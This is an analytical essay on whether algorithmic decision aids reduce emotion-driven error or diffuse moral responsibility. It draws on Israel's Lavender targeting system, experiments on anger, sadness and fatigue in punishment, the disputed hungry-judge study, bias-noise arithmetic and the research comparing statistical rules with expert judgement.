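# Does Replacing Emotional Human Judgment with Machines Reduce Harm or Hide Who Is Responsible?

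## What is claimed for an unfeeling machine, and the objection

Courts, hospitals, banks and armies use software to help them judge individual cases, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date, whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a borrower will repay, or whether a man belongs to an armed group. "Machine" here covers everything from a points table that a clerk could fill in by hand to programs that learn patterns from millions of records. Supporters say that machines avoid the errors people make when they are angry, grieving or exhausted. Critics say that machines also make harmful decisions easier, because the people who decide feel less responsible or expect less blame.

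One Israeli intelligence officer's remark contains both the claim for an unfeeling machine and the objection to it. In April 2024 the Guardian published testimony from officers who had used Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army replied that Lavender is "simply a database" (The Conversation, *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*). The officer said that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, and trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier. "The machine did it coldly," the officer said. "And that made it easier" (the Guardian's English wording, reprinted in the blog post *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas*, Outside the Beltway).

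The officer was one of six who spoke to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) quotes the remark at greater length. In the longer version, the officer says the soldier lost a friend two days earlier and that the statistical approach holds people to a fixed standard. The officer also calls the amount of bombing illogical and unlike anything they remember.

Trusting the mechanism over the soldier is a judgement about accuracy, while "easier" describes the experience of the person using the machine. It could mean less work, since Abraham's interviewees also talked about the time they saved, or it could mean less guilt, and a single anonymous remark isn't enough to tell which. But the officer treats coldness as a virtue and then, a sentence later, as the reason the killing became easier.

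### The case for the machine

Supporters reason roughly as follows:

1. Anger, grief or tiredness pulls a person's judgement away from what the evidence supports.
2. A machine has none of these states, and gives the same answer to the same case every time.
3. People act on the machine's answer where they would otherwise have acted on their own.
4. So they make fewer errors, and fewer people come to harm through error.

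The roboticist Ronald Arkin holds that designers can build military robots without "emotions that cloud their judgment", a view that Renic and Schwarz (2023) quote and reject in *Crimes of Dispassion*. Olivier Sibony, who wrote the book *Noise* with Daniel Kahneman and Cass Sunstein, makes a similar claim about civilian decisions in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, where he says that with an algorithm there is "no mood, no temperature". Kahneman says in the same interview that judges' sentences can vary with the temperature outside.

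The strength of step 1 depends on the kind of emotion. Psychologists call a feeling *incidental* when a person carries it into a decision from something unrelated, as when a teacher who is angry about a parking ticket marks the next essay harshly. A feeling is *integral* when it comes from the decision itself. The psychologist Jennifer Lerner, interviewed in *Jennifer Lerner on Emotions and Decision Making* (Gavel, 2015), gives the example of an investor who feels anxious about a risky investment while considering it.

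Lerner counts the investor's anxiety as a rational input, and decent evidence supports this. Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion and Decision Making*, describe patients with injuries to a brain area that integrates emotion with thought, who kept choosing the riskier of two financial options, even to the point of bankruptcy, although they understood that it was the worse choice. Emotion about the decision itself can also mislead: someone afraid of flying may drive instead, although driving the same distance is more dangerous. Pham, in *Emotion and Rationality*, reviewed findings from several disciplines and concluded that any blanket verdict on whether emotion is rational would be misleading.

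The grieving soldier is a more complicated example than the officer acknowledges. The soldier's grief is not evidence of whether a particular man belongs to Hamas, so it is incidental and that decision is better without it. But someone must also judge whether killing that man is worth killing the family in the house with him. A soldier might feel pity or horror at that, and those feelings are integral to the judgment. A machine has none of these feelings, so step 2 removes a possible restraint along with a source of error.

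Step 4 also needs explaining, because there are two kinds of error. *Bias* is error that goes in the same direction across cases, and *noise* is unwanted variation, where similar cases get different decisions depending on the judge, the day or the mood. Collins, who blogs about behavioural science, repeats an example from Kahneman and colleagues, in which a bathroom scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy is biased, and one that gives a new reading each time you step on it is noisy.

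Emotion can produce either noise or bias. If one analyst in twenty is in mourning, the result is mostly noise, since a target's fate depends on which analyst handles the file. If the whole unit lost people on the same day, everyone's judgement may be biased in the same direction. A fixed rule removes the noise completely, which Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, counts as an important gain because it prevents unequal treatment. The rule is less certain to remove bias. Sunstein and Sibony both warn that an algorithm built from biased human judgements will repeat the same error in every case.

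### The objection

The critics' chain starts from the machine's presence and says nothing about its accuracy:

1. A machine takes part in a decision that will harm someone.
2. The people in charge feel that the result is less their own doing, or expect others to blame them less for it.
3. Guilt and fear of blame had been holding these people back, and both now weigh less.
4. So they accept more harm than they would have accepted on their own, either in a single decision or by taking many more decisions.

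The political theorist Elke Schwarz (2025) argues in *On the new demise of ethics* that abstraction separates the consequences of an act from "the moral weight of taking responsibility". Villegas-Galaviz and Martin (2023) make a similar argument beyond war in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*. Researchers use the idea of moral distance to explain why people treat those they cannot see worse than those they can, and AI reduces face-to-face contact. Abraham told Democracy Now! that AI-based warfare lets people "escape accountability".

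Schwarz and Abraham are describing different things. *Felt responsibility* is how far a person regards an outcome as their own doing. A driver who dents a parked car on an empty street at night may feel it strongly, even though nobody will ever ask about the dent. *Accountability* means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences for it. A restaurant manager has to answer to the health inspector for a fridge that broke down overnight, but may not feel at fault. Keeping records does not create accountability. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) includes the heading "Traceability is not Accountability". A log can show who approved a strike, but somebody still has to ask about it and have the power to act on the answer.

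The difference matters for remedies, because a tribunal that questions officers closely might restore their fear of blame without changing their private sense of authorship.

Step 2 is an empirical claim, and experiments have had mixed results. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants overseeing a system felt less responsible when they had only one action to select than when they had two or more. In the four studies of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people assigned more responsibility to a human who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another human.

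Critics tend not to examine step 3, which assumes that the reluctance did good. It often did, but cancer doctors, whom Lerner's group also planned to study, may be an exception. They find it very hard to recommend ending chemotherapy, and if that leads some of them to prolong useless treatment, a machine that made the recommendation easier would help their patients.

### Informing, recommending, deciding

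Both chains look different depending on whether the machine gives a prediction or a recommendation. A *prediction* estimates how likely something is, such as a 20 percent chance of rain in a weather app. A *recommendation*, such as "take an umbrella", adds a value judgement about how bad getting soaked is compared with carrying an umbrella on a dry day. The *threshold* is the chance of rain at which the app starts recommending an umbrella.

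If getting soaked is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella on a dry day, it makes sense to carry one whenever the chance of rain, p, satisfies 3p > 1 − p, or p > 25 percent. For someone who minds a soaking nine times as much, the threshold is 10 percent. At a 20 percent chance, the second person takes an umbrella and the first doesn't, though both have read the forecast correctly. A more accurate app would not settle their disagreement. The person who sets the threshold for an umbrella also suffers if it is set badly, whereas in a courtroom or a war the harm falls mostly on someone else.

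A machine can inform, recommend or decide. When it informs, a judge sees a defendant's estimated risk of missing court and decides how much risk is too much. When it recommends, someone has set a threshold in advance, the screen shows "release" or "detain", and the judge either follows the recommendation or *overrides* it. When it decides, action follows from the output without anyone choosing in that case, although people have still written the rule, set the threshold and switched the machine on. Renic and Schwarz explain that military writers divide this last arrangement further, into systems with a human "on the loop", who supervises, and systems with humans "out of the loop", which no one supervises.

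In practice these arrangements blur into one another, and the middle one is the least stable. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) describes a model in which an algorithm recommends a number between 0 and 1 to a "judge", who then picks the final number. The algorithm aims to bring that final number as close as possible to the ideal one. Suppose, to take an invented case, that the ideal is 0.6, the judge leans towards 0.4, and the judge always settles halfway between their own view and the advice. If the algorithm truthfully recommends 0.6, the judge picks 0.5, but if it recommends 0.8, the judge picks 0.6. The judge still signs every decision, but whoever designed the recommendation has chosen the result.

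Pressure can also come from outside the software. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), McLaughlin and Spiess model a person who chooses between a safe and a risky option after seeing a recommendation. Models of advice usually assume that it changes what people believe. Here it can also change what people want, for instance because departing from the recommendation triggers an audit or a backlash. People in the model then follow the recommendation more often than its information alone would justify. More auditing may therefore fail to answer the objection, because an audit that examines only overrides discourages people from overriding.

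### How both can be true

The case for the machine is mainly that it judges each case more accurately. The objection is that it may lead people to accept more harm and act more often. Both can be true of the same system, and because total harm is the harm per decision multiplied by the number of decisions, it can rise even as accuracy improves.

A hypothetical benefits office suspends payments to people it suspects of fraud. Its staff suspend 100 people a month and are wrong about 20 of them. The office then buys software that halves the error rate to 10 percent. Suspending someone now takes a click and weighs on nobody in particular, so the office suspends 300 people a month and is wrong about 30. Each decision is more likely to be correct, but more innocent people lose their income. At the new error rate, the office wrongly suspends fewer people than before only if it suspends fewer than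 200 a month in total. It also catches 270 real cases of fraud a month instead of 80, and deciding whether that justifies ten more wrongful suspensions requires a value judgement as well as the error rates.

Something like this may have happened in Gaza. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that AI could refine targeting but says the evidence suggests that the Israeli military had used it more for speed than for accuracy. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), an essay on responsibility for civilian harm, argues more generally that AI can systematically raise or lower civilian deaths, depending on the decision system around it. Whether unfeeling machines are better therefore depends on which feelings the machine displaces, who sets the threshold and in what state of mind, whether the number of decisions grows, and whether anyone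 still has to answer for them.

Outside the Beltway called the AI a distraction, arguing that people, presumably senior ones, had chosen to strike men in their homes and had set the number of civilians they were willing to kill. People do seem to have set the limits, but they might not have set the same ones, or acted on them thousands of times, if their officers had had to pick every target by hand.

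## How anger, grief and fatigue change judgements

Supporters of replacing human judgement with machines start from the claim that anger, grief and fatigue pull people's judgements away from the evidence. Psychologists have tested this claim on students in laboratories, and economists and lawyers have looked for these effects in court and clinic records. The evidence is strongest for anger and weakest for grief, and the most famous study of tired decision-makers is among the most disputed.

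### Anger and blame

An emotion comes with a quick reading of the situation, which psychologists call an *appraisal*. *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker* (Lerner and Tiedens, 2006) reviews research on the appraisal that comes with anger. Angry people feel certain about what happened, hold another person responsible for it, and believe they can still do something about it. Sad people are more likely to blame the same bad event on circumstances, and frightened people are unsure what caused it.

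Lerner and Tiedens argue that anger's effects on judgement outlast the event that caused it. Someone who has just had a row with their landlord, and then finds that a colleague's report is late, is already inclined to blame somebody. They will more readily assume that the colleague was lazy than that a train was cancelled. They will also feel surer of that explanation, and so see less reason to ask what happened.

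In *Rage and reason*, Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) tested whether anger spreads in this way. They gave 133 undergraduates what looked like two unrelated studies in one hour. In the first, 106 of the students watched a film scene in which a man beats up a helpless teenager, and the other 27 saw no film. Before the scene, the experimenters told 27 of the viewers that the attacker had been appropriately punished and 29 that he had escaped punishment on a technicality. They told the remaining 50 nothing about his fate.

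The "second study" consisted of four stories about people whose carelessness or dishonesty hurt someone. In one, a parking attendant leaves a car with a faulty brake at the top of a hill, and it rolls into a motor scooter. In another, a foreman notices a loose safety guard but keeps the assembly line running until the end of the day, and a worker loses two fingers. The students rated how intentional each act was, how much blame and punishment the person deserved, and how much money the victim should get. No student guessed that the film had anything to do with the stories.

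The film made all three groups equally angry. Their anger averaged about 4.2 on an eight-point scale, against 1.6 for the students who saw no film, and hearing that the attacker had been punished did not reduce it. But anger was linked to harsher judgements only among students who believed the attacker had got away with it. In that group, differences in anger accounted for 51 percent of the differences in how harshly students judged the people in the stories, compared with 0 to 3 percent in the other groups.

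Goldberg and colleagues explain this by arguing that anger pushes people to right wrongs. People who believe a wrongdoer has got away with it become "intuitive prosecutors", quicker to see guilt in the next person they judge and to punish it. Once someone has dealt with the wrongdoer, people no longer feel this push, even if they are still angry.

Most students punished an act more if they thought it more intentional, which is roughly what a judge is legally required to do. Among those who believed the attacker had escaped, that link fell from 0.43 to 0.26 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for anger. These students seem to have punished partly because they were angry, whatever they thought the person had intended.

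Only 29 people were in the crucial group, though, so the true figure behind that 51 percent could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 70 percent, and a fall from 0.43 to 0.26 is weak evidence. The news of the attacker's escape did not simply make everyone in that group harsher. The eight students whom the film barely angered punished slightly less than equally calm students who knew he had been punished, although the gap could easily be chance.

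There is also a problem of cause and effect. The experimenters assigned the attacker's fate at random, but not the amount of anger that each student felt, and people who anger easily may also be people who punish readily. Ask and Pina (2011), in *On Being Angry and Punitive*, made this criticism and ran an experiment that avoids the problem. (They also write that anger predicted harshness among the students who heard nothing about the attacker's fate, but the 1999 figures show no such link.)

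Ask and Pina assigned 143 students at a Swedish university to an angry, a sad or a neutral state. The angry group imagined working for an unfair boss who took credit for their work. Everyone then read about Jakob, the treasurer of a sports club, who kept about $1,000 of the club's money after some building work and said he forgot to return it. Angry students wanted to punish Jakob more than neutral students did, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale.

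The angry students also thought it more likely that Jakob had meant to keep the money, and that belief accounted for most of their extra severity. Here anger changed what the students thought Jakob intended, whereas in *Rage and reason* it seemed to change how much punishment people wanted for the same facts. If anger distorts how an official reads a case, a machine's prediction might correct the error. But it does nothing about an official who reads the case correctly and, out of anger, wants a harsher punishment.

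### Whether the anger effect replicates

There seems to be no exact repeat of *Rage and reason*, but researchers have tested the same idea with real money, and the results conflict. *Investigating the Causal Effects of Anger on Costly Third-Party Punishment* reports eight studies with 3,328 people in total. One player divided money between themselves and another player, and the participant, as a third player, could pay to punish an unfair split. In five of the studies, some participants first imagined or remembered an infuriating event unrelated to the game. This made them angry, but they punished no more than calm participants did.

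The other three studies used anger about the unfair split itself, and there angry participants did punish more. Two of them changed only how the split was described. Some participants saw a player *take* a lot from the other, and some saw a player *give* little, but the final division was the same. Taking made people angrier, and they punished it more. In the last study, participants told to let their feelings build up punished more than those told to stay neutral.

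This is a serious problem for the claim that a bad mood makes people harsher towards strangers. The sample is more than twenty times the size of the one in *Rage and reason*, and a participant who watches other people's money change hands is in much the same position as a judge. Two other papers support the claim. *Anger motivates costly punishment of unfair behavior* (2014) found that participants angered by an unrelated task punished more. *Ire and punishment*, a study of 210 people, found that unrelated anger made children, adolescents and adults punish unequal offers more when they were the victims. Unrelated anger may affect victims more easily because they already have a grievance.

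These results may differ because unrelated anger matters mainly where there is something to interpret. In the money game everyone can see the split, and nobody has to guess whether the player meant it, whereas Jakob's case depends entirely on a guess. If that is right, mood would matter little in a case with clear facts, such as a speeding fine with a photograph, and more where an official has to infer intent or membership from fragments of evidence. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

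*Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) gives a little support to the theory that appraisals carry over to later judgements. It repeated the 2001 experiments behind the theory with 780 Americans online. The theory correctly predicted how optimistic people were about risks in general, and about ambiguous events in particular, but it failed for unpleasant events and for people's willingness to take risks. The study tested judgements about people's own futures, not about somebody else's guilt.

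Anger may also make people think less carefully. *Losing your temper and your perspective*, by Yip and Schweitzer, found across six studies that angry people were less likely to consider how a situation looked to someone else. This held whether or not the anger had anything to do with that person. Yip and Schweitzer attribute the effect to arousal, the bodily state of being keyed up, and cite earlier work in which angry people relied more on stereotypes.

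Angry people don't always stop thinking early. Inbar and Gilovich (2011), in *Angry (or Disgusted), but Adjusting?*, asked 113 undergraduates questions such as when the second European explorer after Columbus reached the West Indies. People tend to start from 1492 and move forward until the date seems about right. Students who had watched an infuriating film moved further from their starting point than those who had watched a frightening one. The gap was 0.39 standard deviations, a small to medium effect by psychologists' usual standards. The study had no neutral group, so fear may have shortened the search rather than anger lengthening it.

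Inbar and Gilovich think the certainty that comes with anger gives people confidence in whatever they are already doing. That would make anger more dangerous than carelessness in some jobs. An angry investigator who begins by looking for signs of guilt may look for them very thoroughly.

### Accountability as a check on anger

One way to keep anger out of a decision is to give the decision to a machine, and another is to make people expect to be questioned about it. Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock tested the second in *Sober second thought* (1998), an earlier experiment with similar negligence stories. Students watched either a film that made them angry or a neutral one. Half expected to have to justify their judgements afterwards, and the other half expected to stay anonymous.

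Among the anonymous students, those who had seen the infuriating film punished more harshly. Expecting to explain themselves did not make students less angry, but it reduced the influence of their anger on the punishments they chose, and they relied more on the evidence about what each person in the stories had done.

Suppose an angry official starts using a system that recommends whom to detain, and expects fewer questions because following the system looks like sufficient justification. The system may predict better than the official would. But wherever the official still has a choice, such as how severely to treat the person or whether to look for mitigating facts, the official is still angry and no longer has that reason to hold the anger in check. This is an inference, because the experiment used students judging made-up cases and did not involve machines. It does suggest that a machine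 should be compared with an angry person who expects questions, not just with an angry person.

The students also knew about the questions before they decided. An inquiry that officials didn't expect can punish a bad decision years later, but it can't improve it. Yip and Schweitzer found an even simpler remedy in their last study. Prompting people to name the true source of their anger weakened its effect on how well they considered another point of view. This works only for incidental anger, since people who are angry about the case itself already know the source.

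### Sadness and grief

Sadness seems to affect punishment much less than anger does. In the experiment about Jakob the treasurer, Ask and Pina had a third of the students imagine that their grandfather had died of cancer and that they could not be with him at the end. These students became very sad, but they judged Jakob's intentions and his punishment almost exactly as the neutral group did.

This fits the theory, since a death from cancer has no culprit, and sadness comes with the sense that circumstances are to blame. It rules out the idea that any unpleasant feeling makes people harsher. According to research that Yip and Schweitzer review, sadness also makes people spend more and choose smaller sums of money sooner over larger sums later, and it can make them think more systematically. But Inbar and Gilovich found that sad people stopped adjusting their estimates sooner than disgusted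 people did.

None of these experiments recruited people in mourning, let alone grieving officials who had to make decisions about others. Imagining a grandfather's death for a few minutes is not much like losing someone. Grief goes on for months and can include anger, guilt and bad sleep, so the results of an experiment on sadness alone may not apply well to it.

That makes it hard to say much about the grieving soldier whom the Israeli officer trusted less than the "statistical mechanism". Other people, not cancer, killed the soldier's friend, and from the soldier's point of view most of them were still at large. This is closer to the film in which the attacker got away than to the story about the grandfather, which suggests the danger in the soldier's judgement would come more from anger than from sorrow.

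American reactions to the attacks of September 11, 2001 offer some indirect support for this. Lerner and Tiedens report that anger was the most common emotion in a nationally representative sample, and was still the most common when the same people were asked a year later. When experimenters stirred up that anger again, it changed what people thought about terrorism and their chances of catching flu, and which policies they supported. Most of them had presumably lost nobody in the attacks, but the finding suggests that the bias shared by a unit that lost people on the same day could extend to a whole country.

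### Juvenile courts after a football defeat

Students in laboratory experiments have no experience of sentencing and nothing at stake. Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, instead compared all juvenile court decisions in Louisiana between 1996 and 2012 with the results of Louisiana State University's prominent football team. Judges gave longer sentences in the week after the team lost a game it had been expected to win. Sentences did not change after unexpected wins or after losses in games that had been expected to be close.

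In the working-paper version of the study, an unexpected LSU football loss added about 35 days, or 7 percent, to juveniles' sentences, according to ABA Journal's *Louisiana juveniles got longer sentences after unexpected LSU football losses, study finds*. The average sentence, which could include probation as well as custody, was 513 days. The increase was 63 days when the team had been among the top ten in the country, and 74 days when the judge had attended the university. The extra time fell mainly on black defendants, whose sentences rose by about 46 days, or almost 9 percent, according to the working paper as quoted in Worsham's *STUDY*.

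Nobody measured the judges' feelings, so their role is inferred from the timing of the games. Still, it is hard to see why teenagers' offences would be more serious after an upset loss but not after a narrow defeat. The larger effect among judges who graduated from the university also fits an emotional explanation. I would be more cautious about the exact sizes of the effects, because they come from one team in one state and the estimate for graduates rests on fewer cases.

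The harm to defendants is a mixture of noise and bias. Unexpected defeats are rare, so they barely change the average sentence over sixteen years. But they add noise, because two teenagers with the same offence could get sentences a month apart if one of them came to court in the week after such a defeat. The extra time also fell mainly on black defendants, which is bias.

### Fatigue and hunger

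The best-known evidence on tired decision-makers comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, that eight experienced judges made over 50 days. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and nearly none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65 percent after the meal.

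Danziger and colleagues suggest that repeated decisions wear judges out, and that worn-out judges fall back on the easiest option, leaving the prisoner where he is. Refusing did seem easier, since favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and had written verdicts almost twice as long. The researchers did not measure the judges' mood or tiredness, and they could not separate the effect of food from that of rest. Of the 16 parole board members they surveyed, 15 thought the order of cases made no difference, and none picked the pattern found in the data.

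The fall from 65 percent to nearly zero overstates what happened to most prisoners. Sessions varied a lot in length, so only a few long ones had cases in the late positions where the rate gets close to zero. In the paper's supplement, the fall is about 45 percentage points when only the first 80 percent of cases in each session are counted, which is still very large.

Critics doubt that the order of cases was random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people who took part in the hearings and learned that boards try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually go last. In their data, prisoners without a lawyer succeeded 15 percent of the time, against 35 percent for those with one. Danziger's team replied that the decline remained when they took legal representation into account, but Chatziathanasiou (2022) points out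 in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that they did not say how much. Danziger's team also denied that cases came in order of prison, but had data on this for only five of the 50 days.

Legal representation can't fully explain the fall. Even if every session began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones, the difference in their success rates would produce a fall of 20 percentage points, not 45 or 65. Lawyers who put their strongest clients first could add to that fall.

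Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found that the length of the cases could also explain the effect. He simulated a judge who never gets tired, decides every case correctly, and has a rough time limit for each session. If the next case looks too long to fit, she takes her break first and hears it afterwards. Because favourable rulings take longer, most of the cases she hears just before a break end in refusal.

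Glöckner's figures show how strong this effect can be. Cases that deserve a favourable ruling make up 36 percent of the total. With five minutes left, 12 percent of them would still fit, compared with 46 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 cases, that is about 43 favourable and 294 unfavourable ones, so only 13 percent of the cases the judge hears at that point would succeed, although she has not treated anybody unfairly. The long cases she postponed then raise the success rate just after the break.

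This requires the judge to have some idea of how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Danziger's team say that judges did not know the details of upcoming cases. When Glöckner simulated judges without this foresight, a smaller fall of roughly 15 percent remained, because the original analysis had left out the last 5 percent of cases in each session. His simulation shows only that the pattern could arise without tired judges.

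The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. It is almost two standard deviations, and psychologists already call 0.8 large. Chatziathanasiou repeats a remark by the psychologist Daniel Lakens that if hunger affected people this strongly, society would fall into "minor chaos" every day just before noon. When 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants jointly tested whether using up self-control on one task makes people worse at the next, they found an effect of 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

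Chatziathanasiou is mainly concerned with how people use the study. Writers who favour algorithms in court often cite hungry judges as proof that human judgement is so arbitrary that almost any software would be better. If the real effect of hunger is a few percentage points, or zero, they are comparing the software with a much worse judge than the one it would replace.

The evidence that lost sleep makes judges harsher is not much stronger. In *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers*, Cho, Barnes and Guanara estimated that US federal judges gave sentences about 5 percent longer on the Monday after the clocks go forward, when Americans have lost an hour of the weekend, than on the Mondays before and after. Spamann (2018) disputed this in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?* In an earlier draft, he objected that the result was reversed on a second measure of harshness, and that it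 was statistically significant only because of unexplained choices about which sentences to include and how to transform the data. His own reanalysis of the same years found no significant effect.

Medical studies have much larger samples. In *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (2014), Linder and colleagues examined more than 21,000 visits to American clinics for coughs, sore throats and similar infections. Doctors prescribed antibiotics more often as a morning or afternoon session wore on, and the odds of a prescription were about a quarter higher in the fourth hour than in the first. Prescribing is the easier option because explaining to a patient why they don't need a pill takes time. But patients seen late in a session may differ from those seen early, a weakness the parole study shares.

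Andersson and colleagues ran a stricter test in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025). They used records from a national telephone service whose staff decide how urgently callers need care. The work is difficult and repetitive, and in parts of the data, shift schedules made it nearly random how tired the person answering a call was. The researchers expected tired staff to drift towards their own habitual answer and to rate cases as more urgent. They found neither effect, and in every main test the data were more than 22 times as probable if tiredness made no difference as if it had the effect they expected.

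These studies cover ordinary working days and, at worst, one night of short sleep. They don't show that a doctor at the end of a 30-hour shift, or a soldier who has hardly slept for a week, judges as well as a rested one.

### How much of this a machine could remove

The best-supported effect is that people punish more when they are angry about the act they are judging. All three studies that tested this in the large series on the money game found it. The effect of unrelated anger is less certain, since it added about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale in an ambiguous case but nothing in five larger tests where the facts were plain. The football study suggests that a similar effect can add 7 percent to real sentences in some weeks. Sadness alone has shown no effect on punishment, and ordinary fatigue probably has little or none. The hungry-judge finding should not be used to argue for machines,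 at least not with the original numbers.

The supporters' argument for machines is strongest for incidental emotion, which has nothing to do with the case being judged. Nobody defends a longer sentence because of a football match. But the experiments find the clearest effects for integral anger, which is a response to the case itself and is much less obviously a mistake. Participants in the money game punished a player who took money more harshly than one who gave little, even though the victim ended up with the same amount. An economist might call that an error, but many people think that taking is worse than not giving, and would say that the angry participants had noticed something the final sums leave out. Whoever builds a machine to decide such cases has to choose between these views, and the machine will then apply that choice to everyone.

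## What a consistent rule removes from human error, and what it keeps

Applying the same fixed rule to everyone also keeps moods out of the result. The rule can't be harsher in the week after a football defeat than in any other week. The benefit depends on how much human error comes from such changes in mood, and a short formula separates that error from other kinds.

### The arithmetic of bias and noise

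Suppose a court could look up the right sentence for every case and compare it with the sentence the judge gave. Each difference is an error in months, positive when the judge was too harsh and negative when he was too lenient. His bias is then the average error, and his noise is the standard deviation of the errors, their typical distance from that average. Daniel Kahneman gives the relation between them in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

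mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The left-hand side is the average of the squared errors. The formula holds because each error is the bias, b, plus a remainder, e, that varies by case, and (b + e)² = b² + 2be + e². The remainders average zero, so the middle term does too. Kahneman calls the equation "completely trivial", but he suspects that noise often causes more error than bias does.

Suppose a judge's sentences run 2 months too long on average and vary with his mood and the occasion, with a standard deviation of 6 months. His mean squared error is 2² + 6² = 40. A rule that always gave the sentence he would give on an average day would keep the 2-month bias but remove the variation. The error would fall by nine-tenths, to 4, even though the rule is based only on his own judgment.

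Suppose instead that someone builds the rule from the sentences the judge gave after a notorious murder, when he was vengeful and gave everyone 8 months too many. This rule has no scatter either, but its average squared error is 64, compared with 40 for the moody judge. A rule without scatter has a lower error than the judge only if its bias is below about 6.3 months, the square root of 40.

The formula treats a month too many and a month too few as equally bad. If the moody judge's errors follow a bell curve, a little over a third of his defendants get less than they should, while the vengeful rule gives everybody too much. If punishing too much is worse than punishing too little, the vengeful rule is even worse than the figures suggest.

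The example also favors rules because it assumes they take every relevant fact into account. A real rule uses only the facts on a form, and two defendants with identical forms may deserve different sentences, perhaps because one of them has paid the money back. If facts missing from the form typically shift the right sentence by 5 months, the rule that copies the judge's average has an error of 4 + 25 = 29. If they typically shift it by more than 6 months, a judge who takes them into account does better than the rule, even counting the judge's bad days.

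### Simple rules against expert judgement

Researchers were comparing rules with experts long before they had computers. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes a 1928 study of men who came before the Illinois parole board. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age and whether he had held a job, and gave him a point for each favourable one. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

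Two prison psychiatrists had judged the same men. When Burgess set the cutoff at ten points, 86 percent of the men he marked as safe stayed out of trouble, compared with 85 and 80 percent for the psychiatrists. Of the men he expected to break parole, 51 percent did, compared with 30 and 51 percent for the psychiatrists. The score did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each task, and the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" while the score could not.

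The psychologist Paul Meehl collected comparisons like this in a 1954 book. He concluded that when the expert and the rule have the same facts, and the question has only a few possible answers, the rule will never do worse. Recht also reports two later reviews. In 2000, Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 predictions and found the mechanical method better by roughly five percentage points or more in 46 percent of them, about level with the experts in 48 percent, and clearly worse in fewer than 6 percent. A 2006 review of 48 predictions favoured statistical methods in 52 percent and experts in 10 percent.

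These totals don't show how much of the rules' advantage comes from consistency. The best evidence on that is *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) by Lewis Goldberg (not the Goldberg of the anger experiment). He observed that a clinician "has his days", when boredom, fatigue or illness leads him to judge the same facts differently. He used ratings by 29 psychologists, who had judged from 11 questionnaire scores how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, he worked out the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings. The resulting model contained no information about the patients' actual diagnoses and applied the psychologist's usual weights to every patient.

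Goldberg then correlated both with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The typical psychologist reached 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings reached 0.35, and a model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed much of the scatter. A formula built from the diagnoses themselves, which added three of the questionnaire scores and subtracted two, reached 0.44.

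Making a psychologist consistent raised the correlation by 0.03, while learning the weights from the right answers raised it by 0.16. Most of the improvement came from better weights, which weakens the case for using machines mainly because they have no moods. But the comparison misses constant bias, because the correlation would be the same if a psychologist rated every patient two steps too high.

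Dawes (1979) argues in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that experts are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, noted specific features and rated each case's overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but the features the doctors had noted did, once a statistical formula combined them.

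Even a crude formula can predict better than human judgement. At the University of Oregon, Dawes predicted how faculty would later rate graduate students by giving equal weight to their test scores, their grades and the selectivity of their previous college. His predictions correlated 0.48 with the later ratings, against 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgement, although the committee's figure rests on only 23 students. Equal weights aren't based on anyone's past decisions, so they can't reflect the moods behind them.

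Later work has mostly confirmed that rules have an advantage over unaided judgement, but a modest one. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a survey across psychology, medicine, forensics and finance that put the advantage at 0.12 standard deviations, which psychologists would call very small. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgements, found that total scores on risk tools predicted violent offending, and offending in general, significantly better than unaided judgement. Medical diagnosis is a partial exception. In the few direct comparisons, checklists seldom did better than doctors, and the differences probably came from how many missed cases were considered acceptable.

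Recht thinks the rules' success is nearly true by definition. Suppose ten prisoners have identical forms, and in the past seven out of ten such men reoffended. A rule that predicts all ten will reoffend will be right about seven times. A psychiatrist who sees only the forms and predicts that some of the ten won't reoffend will be right less often on average. As long as the future resembles the past and predictions are scored on average, nobody with the same facts can do better than the best rule.

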